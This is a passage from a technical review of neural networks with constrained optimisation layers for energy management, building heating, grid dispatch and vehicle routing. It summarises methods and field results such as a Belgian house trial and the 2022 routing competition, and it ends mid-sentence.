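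According to *EcoNet* (2025), this method is hard to use in homes because it needs a reasonably accurate model, which may not exist and can go out of date when devices or habits change. Ruddick adds that model predictive control doesn't correct itself when its predictions are poor, whereas reinforcement learning can, but often only after long training. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested both methods in one house in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025). They estimated that a new installation would need about five days of control work for model predictive control and two for reinforcement learning, plus four days of setup for either.

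A network with a constrained optimisation layer still needs a model of its constraints, but that model can be much smaller than one used for planning. Modelling the house's grid limit takes one line of arithmetic and a live meter reading, while planning the evening takes forecasts of load, sunshine and prices. This advantage shrinks when constraints depend on future conditions, as with the car that must be fully charged by 07:00.

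Direct optimisation is therefore the better choice when the objective is known and easy to optimise, the forecasts are good and the solver finishes in time. It is also better when there are too few decisions to justify training a network, or when the problem changes so often that the network would need constant retraining.

### Preparing a safe decision in advance

Constante Flores and colleagues keep the feasibility guarantee but run the solver before the policy is deployed. They combine a task network, which learns to make good decisions, with a safe network, which only has to produce feasible ones. In their experiments, the safe network is a linear formula, $y_{\text{safe}}=Fx$, where $x$ is the observation.

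In robust optimisation, the branch of operations research that plans for every case within a stated range, a decision rule is a formula that turns observations into decisions. To find $F$, a solver maximises the smallest distance to any limit over all observations in that range. If only the limits depend on the observation, this is a single linear program, solved once.

The output is a mixture of the two decisions:

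$$y=(1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,y_{\text{safe}},\qquad \alpha=\max_i\frac{-s_i^{\text{task}}}{s_i^{\text{safe}}-s_i^{\text{task}}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the room left under limit $i$, which is negative if the decision breaks the limit. The maximum covers only the limits that the task network's decision breaks, and $\alpha$ is zero if it breaks none. A closed-form projection first makes the task network's decision satisfy any equations.

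In the house example, a possible safe rule gives the car half the spare grid capacity and leaves the battery idle. With the household at 2 kW, that means 3.6 kW for the car. The calculation for the usual proposal is:

1. The proposal of 7.4 and 4.0 kW exceeds the available 7.2 kW by 4.2 kW, so $s^{\text{task}}=-4.2$.
2. The safe decision leaves $s^{\text{safe}}=7.2-3.6=3.6$ kW unused.
3. The mixing weight is $\alpha=4.2/(3.6+4.2)=0.54$.
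4. The output is 5.35 kW for the car and 1.85 kW for the battery, which add up to 7.2 kW.

This is close to the nearest feasible decision, but the result depends on the safe rule. If the rule always switches the charger off, the output is 4.67 and 2.53 kW.

Like HardNet, the architecture can in theory approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. The table compares the architecture with Gurobi, which finds the exact optimum, and with the safe rule alone. The five dispatch problems again use the linear approximation.

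| Problem | Gurobi, time | Two networks, time | Two networks, average gap (worst) | Safe rule alone, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond portfolio | 0.2 ms | 2.8 ms | 2.35% (6.37%) | 48.6% |
| Dispatch, 14 nodes | 0.6 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.00% (0.00%) | 31.2% |
| Dispatch, 30 nodes | 1.0 ms | 2.2 ms | 0.00% (0.00%) | 10.2% |
| Dispatch, 57 nodes | 2.1 ms | 2.2 ms | 0.21% (0.68%) | 8.9% |
| Dispatch, 118 nodes | 4.4 ms | 2.3 ms | 1.27% (2.00%) | 21.5% |
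| Dispatch, 200 nodes | 5.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 0.99% (1.78%) | 11.5% |

The two networks violated no constraint on any problem. The safe rule had large gaps, so most of the quality comes from the task network. The solver, Gurobi, was faster than the method on the four smaller problems and took about twice as long on the other two, although Constante Flores and colleagues call their method significantly faster. The method's computing time barely grows with the size of the grid, so its advantage should increase on larger grids.

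The guarantee holds only within the range of observations used to compute the rule. That range was within 10% of nominal demand for the 30- and 200-node grids, and within 30% or 40% for the others. If the range is too wide, there may be no linear rule that is feasible throughout it, even though each situation has a feasible decision.

### Learning the projection

*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (Chzhen and Donti, 2026) replaces the projection with a trained network. The network corrects decisions quickly even when the feasible set is not convex, but it does not strictly guarantee feasibility.

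An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which translates a decision into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which translates it back. Chzhen and Donti train the pair so that codes inside a ball of radius 0.5 correspond to feasible decisions. To correct a proposal, the program encodes it, moves the code into the ball if necessary and decodes the result. Training has two phases:

1. The autoencoder learns to reproduce examples of feasible decisions.
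2. A third network learns to tell feasible decisions from infeasible ones. The autoencoder trains against its verdicts until codes drawn from the ball decode to decisions that it classifies as feasible. Another loss term pushes the codes of infeasible examples out of the ball.

In one test, the feasible set consisted of two separate crescents. Across three types of objective, with 1,500 test problems each, 84% to 97% of the corrected decisions were feasible, and each took about half a millisecond. FSNet's decisions were feasible in 98% to 99% of cases but took 3 to 4 ms. A version with two decoders reached 100% feasibility but had larger optimality gaps. This may be because a continuous decoder maps the ball to a single connected set, so if it never produces an infeasible decision, it can reach only one of the crescents, and the best decision may be in the other.

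A method with a 0.2% failure rate could still get a perfect score on 1,500 problems. The test problems were also small, with at most ten decision variables.

Results in reinforcement learning were weaker. In a simulated navigation task with 1,000 steps per episode, a policy with the learned projection broke a constraint about 24 times per episode, compared with 54 for a Lagrangian method and 167 for an unconstrained one. Its average reward was −1.1, compared with 2.2 for the Lagrangian method and 13.3 for the unconstrained one, so much of the improvement in safety may have come from the policy attempting less of the task.

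*FAITH* also trains a network to imitate projection, because solving the exact projection takes a lot of computation when a robot has many joints. The network's output can be unsafe where it imitates the projection inaccurately.

*Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) trains a network to replace the solver in discrete problems that involve choosing connections in a graph. When both the objective and the constraints were uncertain, the network was 56 to 296 times as fast as giving the same predictions to Gurobi. Its regret was lower in 10 of 16 comparisons, possibly because an exact solver strictly enforces constraints even when they are predicted wrongly.

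### Checking a fast answer with a bound

The methods above don't measure how far a particular decision is from the optimum. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) adds a check that doesn't require knowing the optimum. A proxy here is a network that imitates a solver, and economic dispatch means meeting electricity demand at the lowest cost.

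The check relies on duality. Suppose the problem is to minimise $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax\ge b$. For any $y\ge0$ with $A^\top y=c$, every feasible decision $x$ satisfies

$$b^\top y\;\le\;(Ax)^\top y\;=\;c^\top x.$$

The number $b^\top y$ is therefore a lower bound on the objective value of every feasible decision, including the best one. One network predicts $x$ and another predicts $y$, and repair steps make both satisfy their constraints. If the objective value of $x$ is close enough to the bound, the program accepts $x$. Otherwise it calls a conventional solver.

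Suppose two generators must deliver 100 MW for an hour. Generator A costs €20 per MWh and can deliver up to 60 MW, and generator B costs €50 and can deliver up to 100 MW. The cheapest schedule uses 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B and costs €3,200. The first network proposes 58 and 42 MW, for €3,260. The second predicts an electricity price $\lambda$, which gives the bound

$$100\lambda-60\max(0,\lambda-20)-100\max(0,\lambda-50).$$

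With $\lambda=50$, the bound is €3,200, which proves that the proposed schedule is within 1.9% of the optimum. With $\lambda=49$, the bound is €3,160, which proves only that the same schedule is within 3.2%. If the tolerance is 2%, the program accepts the schedule in the first case and calls the solver in the second. Good predictions of $y$ therefore reduce solver calls without changing any decision.

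Training minimises the difference between the cost and the bound, so it needs no solved examples. Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on 240,000 problems per grid, enough to simulate one day hour by hour in 10,000 scenarios. The last three columns show the combined method's speedup over the solver alone at three tolerances.

| Nodes in grid | Solver alone | Networks alone | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
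| 1,354 | 91 s | 0.03 s | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 200 s | 0.09 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 711 s | 0.64 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

These networks were trained with a loss that does not penalise gaps below 1%, which explains their poor results at 0.5%. Networks trained to reduce every gap were 82 to 168 times as fast as the solver at 0.5%. The comparison seems fair to the solver, which had 24 processor cores with ideal parallelism and a formulation 250 times as fast as a standard one on the largest grid. The networks ran on a high-end graphics processor.

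The feasibility guarantee covers total demand and each generator's range, but not the line limits, which are soft. A schedule may overload a line, but this adds a high penalty to the schedule's cost. A small overload can therefore pass the check if its penalty is within the tolerance.

Training took 70 minutes for the largest grid and 28 for the smallest. At the speeds in the table, the networks must solve about 1.4 million problems on the largest grid, or 4.4 million on the smallest, to save as much computing time as their training took. A planner who simulates many scenarios every day reaches those numbers within weeks. An operator who needs one schedule every few minutes doesn't need the networks, since the solver takes about 71 ms per problem on a single core, even for the largest grid.

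The speed-ups are also averages over a batch. A problem that fails the check takes the full solver time, so a controller with a strict deadline needs either enough time to run the solver or a fallback policy.

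## How well does it work in energy management?

Energy systems suit constrained optimisation layers because engineers know many of the limits and can write them as equations. Most tests have run in simulation, where the model behind the constraints can match the simulated system closely. On real hardware in Belgium, the same kind of layer failed to prevent overloads because its model and measurements were partly wrong.

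### Heating a building

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested their method, PROF, on a detailed simulation of a 600 m² university space in Pittsburgh with hot-water heating. Every 15 minutes, the policy chose a supply water temperature between 20 and 65 °C. While people were present, the space had to stay between 21.9 and 25.5 °C.

A room warms slowly, so a comfort limit at 08:00 already restricts the heating at 05:00. The layer therefore projects a plan for the next three hours, or 12 steps, and carries out only the first step before planning again. It predicts the room temperature $x$ with a linear formula,

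$$x_{k+1}=A\,x_k+B\,u_k+D\,w_k,$$

where $u$ is the water temperature and $w$ describes the weather and the number of people present. On new data, the formula's typical error was 0.14 °C. Every future room temperature is then a weighted sum of the planned water temperatures plus a constant, so the comfort limits become linear constraints on the plan.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the room loses 0.3 °C every 15 minutes and gains 0.01 °C for each degree by which the water exceeds 20 °C. If the room is at 20.4 °C at 05:00 and must reach 21.9 °C by 08:00, the 12 settings must satisfy

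$$20.4-12\times0.3+0.01\sum_{k=1}^{12}(u_k-20)\;\ge\;21.9,$$

which requires an average water temperature of at least 62.5 °C. If the room starts at 20.0 °C, the required average is 65.8 °C. The heating can't deliver that, so the feasible set is empty.

The same thing happened in the simulation on cold mornings, when three hours of full heating could not warm the room to the comfort band in time. Chen and colleagues point out that a longer planning horizon could in principle prevent this. On other days, the layer improved comfort from the start. The network had learned by imitating a simple controller that turned the heating up only when people arrived, but with the layer in place, the policy preheated the room.

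The table compares heating demand from January to March. The last column gives the share of occupants that a standard comfort formula predicts will be dissatisfied.

| Controller | Heating demand (kW) | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 43,709 | 9.5% |
| Gnu-RL, the best earlier learned controller | 34,687 | 9.6% |
| PROF's network and layer, no further training | 37,938 | 8.6% |
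| Same, trained without gradients through the layer | 36,068 ± 2,187 | 9.2% |
| PROF | 33,271 ± 1,862 | 9.7% |

PROF used 4% less heat than Gnu-RL, but the difference of 1,416 is smaller than the spread between PROF's own five training runs. Part of the saving comes from PROF letting the room settle at the lower end of the permitted temperature band, whereas Gnu-RL targeted a fixed temperature. Passing gradients through the layer during training reduced demand by about 8%, which suggests that doing so helped, though those runs also varied widely.

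### Holding voltages within limits

In their second test, Chen and colleagues simulated a neighbourhood with many solar panels. When the panels produce more power than the neighbourhood uses, the voltage rises. The inverters that connect the panels to the grid can lower the voltage by discarding some solar power or by adjusting reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. The policy set both quantities once a second over a simulated week, for 21 solar systems on a 37-node model grid.

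The voltage stayed within 5% of its nominal value at every node for all 604,800 steps, even though the neural network started with random weights. A standard controller let voltages rise too high 22.3% of the time, but it adjusts only reactive power and never discards solar power, so it had fewer ways to prevent violations.

The layer used a linear approximation of the nonlinear power-flow equations. Chen and colleagues built the approximation's known maximum error into the constraints as a margin. As a result, the method wasted more solar power than an optimiser using the exact equations. But that optimiser took 1.02 seconds per decision, longer than the one-second control step, while the network took 4.5 milliseconds and the projection 8.6.

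After a day of training, the policy's decisions nearly matched the best decisions under the linear approximation. Finding the best decisions directly is also a convex problem, with the same constraints as the projection. A solver without a network might therefore have done as well at a similar speed, but Chen and colleagues timed a solver only on the exact version of the problem.

### Searching a value network for the best feasible action

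In 2023, a group at Delft University of Technology presented MIP-DRL in *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Energy Storage Systems* (Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues, 2023). The method trains an actor and a critic as usual, then discards the actor. At each decision, a mixed-integer solver finds the action that the critic rates highest among those that satisfy the constraints. Gros and colleagues recommend this approach over projecting the actor's proposal onto the feasible set.

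To do this, the solver needs the critic as a list of equations and inequalities. The critic consists of units that each compute a weighted sum $v$ of their inputs and output $\max(0,v)$, a function known as ReLU. One unit becomes

$$v=x-s,\qquad 0\le x\le M(1-z),\qquad 0\le s\le Mz,\qquad z\in\{0,1\},$$

where $M$ is a number larger than $v$ can ever be in size. If $z=0$, then $s$ must be zero and $x=v$, which is possible only if $v$ is not negative. If $z=1$, then $x$ must be zero and $s=-v$. In both cases $x$ equals $\max(0,v)$. Without $z$, the solver could represent $v=3$ as $10-7$ and report an output of 10, which would distort the estimate.

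After training, the weights are constants and the current state is known. The remaining unknowns, the action and the values inside the network, appear only in linear expressions. The encoding is therefore exact, and the designer can add any linear limits on the action.

A critic with two units shows how this can differ from projection. Let $a$ be a battery's power, from −2 kW (discharging) to 4 kW (charging), and let the estimated return be

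$$q(a)=\max(0,\;a-1)+\max(0,\;-a).$$

Suppose the best action is to charge at 4 kW, with a value of 3, but the grid limit leaves only 1 kW for charging. Projection reduces the charging power to 1 kW, which has a value of 0. The mixed-integer solver instead selects discharging the battery at 2 kW, which has a value of 2. A small change to the original 4 kW charge would not lead to that action.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 34-node grid with five batteries, using Dutch electricity prices and making a decision every 15 minutes. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are standard actor-critic algorithms. The table shows results for 30 days outside the training data. The cost gap is measured against an optimiser given the whole day's data in advance, so part of it is unavoidable.

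| Method | Cost gap | Voltage violations | Computing time for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 34.3% | 45 | 16 s |
| TD3 | 28.5% | 33 | 16 s |
| DDPG with solver | 10.4% | 0 | 43 s |
| TD3 with solver | 13.2% | 0 | 57 s |
| SAC with solver | 19.3% | 0 | 57 s |

Adding the solver removed the violations and also reduced costs, because the actor networks were poor at finding the actions their critics rated highest. The solver versions took about half a second per decision, easily fast enough for a 15-minute schedule.

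The guarantee is less clear than the zeros suggest. The paper's full scheduling problem limits both voltages and line currents, but the program the solver runs includes only the voltage limits. As printed, that program also lacks the power-flow equations that link voltages to battery power. Those equations are nonlinear, so a mixed-integer linear solver has to approximate them, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

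An earlier version of the method avoids this problem because its constraints apply directly to the actions. *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Hou, Vergara and colleagues, 2023) schedules three generators and a battery hourly. Total supply must match demand, with at most 30 kW exchanged with the main grid. Over 30 test days, the solver version balanced supply and demand every time, at a cost 13.7% above the optimum with perfect foresight. DDPG, TD3 and PPO all failed to maintain this balance and cost 31% to 52% more than the optimum.

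That critic had three layers of 64 units, so its encoding needs up to 192 binary variables. According to the paper, the solving time depends on the size of the neural network, not the energy system. A designer who wants a more accurate critic may therefore have to accept slower decisions.

### Nonlinear grids without a solver

More recent methods enforce the nonlinear power-flow constraints without calling a solver at each decision. In *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026) prepare a safe linear rule in advance, as Constante Flores and colleagues do for linear constraints. To find this rule under nonlinear constraints, they replace the true feasible set with a smaller convex set inside it.

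If the network's proposal is infeasible, the program looks for a feasible point on the straight line between the proposal and the safe decision:

$$u=u_{\text{safe}}+\kappa\,(\hat u-u_{\text{safe}}),\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1.$$

The program tests the midpoint, $\kappa=0.5$. If that point is feasible, it next searches the half nearer the proposal; otherwise, it searches the half nearer the safe decision. Ten such steps narrow $\kappa$ to within 0.001.

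In the house example, the proposal is 7.4 and 4.0 kW and the safe decision is 3.6 and 0 kW, so the midpoint is 5.5 and 2.0 kW. That totals 7.5 kW, which exceeds the available 7.2 kW by 0.3 kW, so the search moves towards the safe decision and ends at about 5.35 and 1.85 kW. The mixing formula of Constante Flores and colleagues gives the same answer directly, but only for linear limits. The search only needs to test whether a point is feasible, so it also works for nonlinear limits. Its result is always feasible because it returns either the safe decision or a point that passed the test.

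The task was to control solar inverters on two test grids, with 33 and 129 nodes, so that little power was lost or discarded. The methods in the last two rows of the table correct the proposals of the network trained with penalties.

| Method | Feasible, 33 nodes | Feasible, 129 nodes | Cost gap, 33 / 129 nodes | Correction time, 33 / 129 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 47.7% | 8.8% | 0.08% / 0.43% | none |
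| Network with penalties | 87.2% | 69.4% | 1.71% / 3.19% | none |
| Projection with a solver | 100% | 100% | 1.89% / 3.37% | 89 / 159 ms |
| Search towards safe rule | 100% | 100% | 1.95% / 3.72% | 3 / 7 ms |

The search was 22 to 28 times as fast as the projection, and its decisions cost only slightly more. Most of the cost gap came from training with penalties, which raised it from 0.08% to 1.71% on the smaller grid. The search then added another 0.24 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for using the search to correct the network trained without penalties, which might give cheaper decisions.

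As with the linear version, the guarantee covers only the range of inputs used to compute the rule. The test cases varied loads and solar power by up to 25% from their nominal values.

*UNION* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee of feasible decisions to handle larger and changing grids. It trains one network on seven grids, including a 4,492-node model of the Korean transmission system. The network sets the generators' power and voltage, and a differentiable layer solves the power-flow equations for the lines currently in service. A repair step then adjusts the generators until every limit is met or the repair fails.

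The result satisfied every limit in 99.56% of test cases, with an average cost gap of 1.23%. On the three largest grids, each case took 108 to 114 milliseconds including the repair. An operator who needs a new schedule every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a failure rate of 0.44% would mean about one failure a day. The program can detect these failures in time to call a conventional solver or another fallback. Klamkin and colleagues' self-certifying networks also pass difficult cases to a solver, but they do so when a schedule may cost too much.

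### When the constraint is a forecast

In Feng and colleagues' system from Osaka University, the solver limits solar power to the amount the network forecasts, so a schedule can rely on more solar power than is actually available. The test therefore compares costs rather than constraint violations.

The policy's input is a compressed version of the solver's latest schedule. It receives no weather data, but Feng and colleagues argue that this input contains enough information about recent conditions. They trained on data from 2016 to 2018 and tested on 2019. The table shows each method's annual cost relative to a schedule made with perfect information, and how much less the university would have paid with the learned forecasts.

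| Method | Cost above perfect information | Saving with learned forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed estimate | 55.3% | 25.3% |
| Predict-then-optimise | 28.0% | 9.4% |
| Training with SPO+ | 25.3% | 7.5% |
| Robust optimisation | 18.8% | 2.5% |
| Stochastic optimisation | 17.7% | 1.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.9% | – |

Feng and colleagues report savings of 12.07% over predict-then-optimise and 9.42% over SPO+. Those figures are percentage-point differences between the gaps in the middle column. As shares of the actual bill, the savings are 9.4% and 7.5%.

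The comparison with SPO+ is also weak evidence, because that loss is not designed for uncertain constraints. Stochastic optimisation, which plans for many possible outcomes at once, is a stronger baseline, and its cost was only 1.5% higher. The solver stopped once a schedule was within 1% of the best one, so this difference may not be meaningful.

Accurate forecasts still mattered. Across all the settings that Feng and colleagues tried, annual cost rose with forecasting error (correlation 0.973). The exception was the most accurate settings, where a smaller error no longer meant a lower cost. Training on cost therefore seems to help mainly once the forecasts are already good.

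### Four houses in Belgium

Ruddick and colleagues ran their trial in Brussels from April to June 2024. It compared four controllers on the replica houses: a simple rule, a decision tree, model predictive control and reinforcement learning. The rule charged the car at full speed and used the battery to cover the household's load. An algorithm evaluated a million candidates in simulation to find a decision tree for each house. The reinforcement learning policy started by imitating the simple rule and then kept learning during the trial.

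The houses had different batteries and solar panels, so the controllers swapped houses every day at 15:00. Each controller ran for 12 days in each house, or 48 days in total. All four used the same safety layer.

| Controller | Electricity cost | Energy drawn above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | €171.7 | 408.4 Wh |
| Decision tree | €171.7 | 27.1 Wh |
| Model predictive control | €172.8 | 295.5 Wh |
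| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | 593.9 Wh |

Reinforcement learning cost 25.5% more than the other methods, but it was still at an early stage, with only 1,152 decisions per house. In an earlier simulation by the same group, a similar policy took about 19 weeks to reach 95% of model predictive control's performance and two years to match it. Ruddick and colleagues estimate that the learning period would cost about €334 per house if costs fell steadily over two years. They suggest this could still be less than the cost of engineering a predictive controller.

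Some of the policy's settings may also have hurt its performance. Its discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.7 per 15-minute step, so a euro saved one hour later counted as 24 cents and a euro saved three hours later as about 1 cent. Storing solar power at noon for the evening therefore added almost nothing to the policy's discounted reward. The reward also left out the monthly charge for peak power, which the objectives of the decision tree and the predictive controller included.

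None of the more elaborate controllers beat the simple rule, although savings were possible. In simulation, a controller with perfect forecasts would have kept costs to about €138. The predictive controller should have achieved some of that saving, and its simulated cost was €157.8. In the real houses, small faults in software and data raised its costs. After one gap in the measurements, for instance, the forecasting program received its data in the wrong order and predicted solar power at midnight. The controller then charged the car too fast and set a new monthly peak.

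### Why the connection still overloaded

The safety layer should have prevented every overload that the car charger and battery could avoid. Ruddick and colleagues traced most of its failures to differences between the layer's model and the hardware.

The most important difference was how the batteries behaved when nearly empty. Two of them stopped discharging at 5% charge, and one of these also lost 500 W of power at 10%. The battery in the fourth house could keep discharging below 10%, but once it stopped, it could not start again until it had charged above that level. The manufacturers' documents did not mention these rules, so the layer's decisions relied on battery power that was not delivered.

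Other errors were smaller. The heaters that imitated the household's consumption differed from their settings by 150 to 200 W. Measurements from different devices arrived at slightly different times, which caused large but brief errors when a cloud passed or a device changed its power.

A safety margin of 0.2 kW would have covered most of the heater error. The battery error is harder to cover, because the fourth house's battery could supply up to 2.5 kW. A margin of that size would take up more than a quarter of the grid connection. It would be better to check whether the battery is delivering the power assumed in the constraint and to update the constraint if it isn't. In an earlier simulation study, members of the same group let the layer's constraint functions adapt to data in this way.

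The layer also limited the wrong quantity at first. A circuit breaker responds to current, which depends on apparent power,

$$S=\sqrt{P^2+Q^2},$$

where $P$ is the active power that does useful work and $Q$ is the reactive power. The layer limited only $P$, as if $Q$ were zero. The imitation loads drew an unexpectedly large amount of reactive power, and the main breaker of one house cut out because its apparent power stayed too high for too long. Ruddick and colleagues then put the limit on $S$. For this equipment, 9.2 kVA of apparent power corresponded to about 8.7 kW of active power, so the original limit had been about 0.5 kW too high.

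The trial's rules made overloads more likely, because every battery had to be full at 15:00, before the controllers swapped houses. If a car was charging at the same time, the house had to supply both at high power. This would not happen in an ordinary home, so the table probably overstates the overloads a household would see.

The decision tree had by far the fewest overloads because it usually charged the car slowly and stayed well below the limit. The layer rarely had to correct it, so errors in the layer's model rarely mattered. This is a practical reason to train a policy to avoid corrections, even when a layer will enforce the constraints.

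The solver itself also failed occasionally, working in 99.97% of about 830,000 runs for each controller. Ruddick and colleagues found no clear cause but suspect numerical instability. At that rate, a home that ran the solver every five seconds would have about five failures a day, so it would need a fallback policy even if its feasible set were never empty.

The formula printed for the correction raises a further question. A projection minimises the sum of the squared corrections, but the paper prints the square of their sum:

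$$\tfrac12\,\big\|(u_1-\hat u_1)+(u_2-\hat u_2)\big\|^2.$$

Under this formula, raising one setting by 1 kW and lowering the other by 1 kW counts as no correction. The solver could therefore change a proposal that was already feasible, or choose freely among many corrections. The text describes the layer as returning the closest feasible action, so the formula may be a misprint. If the software used it as printed, the decisions would still satisfy the constraints as written, but they would not generally be the closest feasible ones.

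### Learned controllers in real buildings

Other learned controllers have run in real buildings, mostly without a solver layer. Ruddick and colleagues list several trials from before 2025:

- In 19 Dutch houses, a learned controller for hot water improved energy efficiency by 20%.
- In an office building, one for radiant heating reduced heating demand by 17% to 18% over three months.
- At a test facility in California, one for heating, cooling and a battery cut costs by up to 39.6% over three weeks.

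The office and California controllers learned in a simulator calibrated for the building and then ran without further exploration. This avoids risky experiments on real equipment but gives no guarantee in new situations. In a four-week trial with eight residential buildings, a simpler controller below the learned one overrode any action that might make the rooms uncomfortable. Ruddick and colleagues criticise such overrides for changing the policy's actions more than necessary and being hard to transfer to other systems.

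Chen and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in a household, run by a team that included two of them. A program projected heating and cooling actions onto limits from an approximate linear model, and the temperature stayed within the permitted band. Training did not pass gradients through the projection, so the result is evidence for the linear model's accuracy but not for PROF's training method.

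A learned policy's place in a building's control system also affects which constraints it has to handle. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that replace the controller of a valve or fan from policies that only choose its target temperature or schedule. PROF's heating policy is of the second kind, because it chooses a water temperature and leaves the existing equipment to reach it. A layer for such a policy can use a simple model of the room, but the model's predictions hold only if the equipment reaches the chosen temperature.

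## How well does it work in allocation, dispatch and routing?

In allocation problems, the constraints are usually simpler than those of a power grid. For example, a job gets one vehicle, a van has a fixed capacity, and a city owns a known number of ambulances. These problems are difficult because the number of possible decisions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. There are about $4\times10^{15}$ ways to divide 32 identical ambulances among 25 stations, so, as with the taxi fleet, a network can't have one output for each.

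Solvers for such problems are mature, and Schiffer and colleagues estimate that mixed-integer solvers became more than 500 billion times faster between 1991 and 2015. But planning for many possible futures is still too slow at industrial scale. Companies also tend to face similar problems every day, such as the same flights with different loads. A conventional solver starts from scratch each time, whereas a network can learn from past days and pass what it has learned to the solver as scores. The tests below therefore all involve something unknown when the decision is due, such as future orders, delays or emergencies.

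### The 2022 routing competition

*The EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* (Kool, Bliek and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which about 50 teams submitted routing programs. The routing-software company ORTEC supplied anonymised data from a US grocery delivery service, including real driving times.

One half of the contest simulated a day of deliveries in five to nine hourly rounds. In each round, the simulator drew 100 new requests and discarded those that no van could reach in time. Every request had a location, an order size and a delivery window. Vans could arrive early and wait, but not arrive late. The program chose which requests to serve now and planned the routes for them. It held back the other requests, hoping to combine them with later ones nearby, but had to serve any request that would miss its window if held for another hour. The number of vans was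 unlimited, and the score was the total driving time. In the other half of the contest, the program knew all requests from the start.

Baty, Jungel and colleagues (2023) describe the winning entry in *Combinatorial Optimization enriched Machine Learning to solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem*. A network gives each waiting request a prize, and a solver picks the routes with the highest total prize minus driving cost.

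Suppose a van must visit customer M now. Customer P lives nearby and would add 6 minutes of driving, while customer Q would need a separate 30-minute trip. With prizes of 10 for P and 12 for Q, the solver serves P and postpones Q. The low prize for Q makes sense if more orders from the same area usually follow, because one van can then deliver them together.

P is worth serving only because a van is already going to M. The winning solver chooses which requests to serve and plans the routes together. Some other teams chose the requests first, so they had to guess what the routes would cost.

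Baty and colleagues prove that, in every round, some list of prizes makes the solver return an optimal decision. Prizes can produce any selection of requests, because a very high prize forces a request into the plan and a very negative one keeps it out. The proof relies on the fact that only the choice of requests affects later rounds, not the routes the vans take.

The network was small, with four hidden layers of ten units each. It learned to imitate routes planned in hindsight for 15 simulated days. The solver was a genetic search, which keeps a collection of route plans, combines good ones and improves them with small changes such as moving a customer to another van. This search doesn't guarantee the best plan, so the gradients were approximate, but training still worked.

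The table shows the three best teams' average driving times, in seconds, on 100 hidden test problems.

| Team | All orders known | Orders arriving during the day | How it anticipated new orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleopatra (winner) | 157,201 | 348,832 | Learned prizes |
| Team SB | 157,214 | 358,161 | Learned priorities |
| OptiML | 157,189 | 359,270 | Simulated future orders |

When orders arrived during the day, the winner's routes took 2.6% less driving time than the next best team's, saving about two and a half hours per simulated day. When all orders were known in advance, the ten finalists were within 0.09% of one another. The organisers had given every team a strong solver, so there was little left to gain except by anticipating new orders. Kool and colleagues conclude that all the best approaches relied on machine learning, although by their own description third-placed OptiML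 simulated future orders instead.

The contest's website, ORTEC's *EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition*, also lists qualifying-round results. Serving every request immediately took 391,197 seconds. A network that the organisers trained to predict which requests a hindsight planner would serve took 419,697 seconds, 7% more. The winner, which also learned from hindsight plans, took 333,491 seconds, 15% less than serving everything immediately. This suggests that combining selection and routing helped a great deal, although the organisers meant their network only as an illustration.

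A program with a good solver can still fail. The tenth finalist's average score when orders arrived over time was about 90 million. Nine failures in 100 tests would produce that average if each were scored as a billion, which is the score the website shows for one unsuccessful team.

### How much did learning add?

Baty and colleagues later compared their policy with simpler ones on 25 test problems, each with 20 random sequences of orders. The baseline is a plan made after all orders are known.

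| Policy | Driving time above hindsight plan | Time limit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Wait as long as possible | 74.1% | 90 s |
| Serve everything immediately | 21.0% | 90 s |
| Plan for one simulated future | 7.1% | 600 s |
| Majority vote over nine simulated futures | 7.0% | 5,400 s |
| Learned prizes | 5.2% | 90 s |

Most of the gain comes from anticipating new orders, even crudely. Planning with a single simulated future, which will rarely resemble the real one, removes about two thirds of the gap left by serving every order immediately. Learned prizes reduced driving by another 1.57% compared with the majority vote and took one-sixtieth of the time.

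That small advantage depends on knowing the distribution from which the simulator drew its orders, which a real company would have to estimate. The majority vote sampled from this distribution, and some of the network's inputs summarised it. Without those inputs, the network's gap rose to 6.8%, almost level with the majority vote, though the speed advantage remained.

Training details also made a large difference. The network did best after training on days with 50 orders per hour, although the test days had 100. Training on days with 100 raised the gap to 13.1%. Baty and colleagues suggest that the network extracts too little structure from large problems. Better training examples didn't reliably help. The gap was 7.6% when the hindsight planner had five minutes per problem, 4.8% with 15 minutes and 5.2% with an hour. Since such choices can matter more than the 1.57% advantage, the results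 on the contest's hidden problems are stronger evidence than these comparisons.

Some dispatch problems don't need a heuristic solver. Baty and colleagues contrast their method with a 2023 controller for driverless taxis by Jungel and colleagues, in which a linear model sets the objective and the solver finds the exact optimum efficiently. Vehicle scheduling also has a fast exact solver, but only if nothing runs late.

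### Vehicle schedules that allow for delays

In vehicle scheduling, each vehicle carries out a sequence of tasks with fixed start and end times. A vehicle can go from one task to another only if it can reach the second in time, and the schedule must cover every task exactly once. If each connection between two tasks has a fixed cost, finding the cheapest schedule is a linear problem, which solvers can handle even with thousands of tasks.

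Delays break this simple structure because they carry over from one task to the next:

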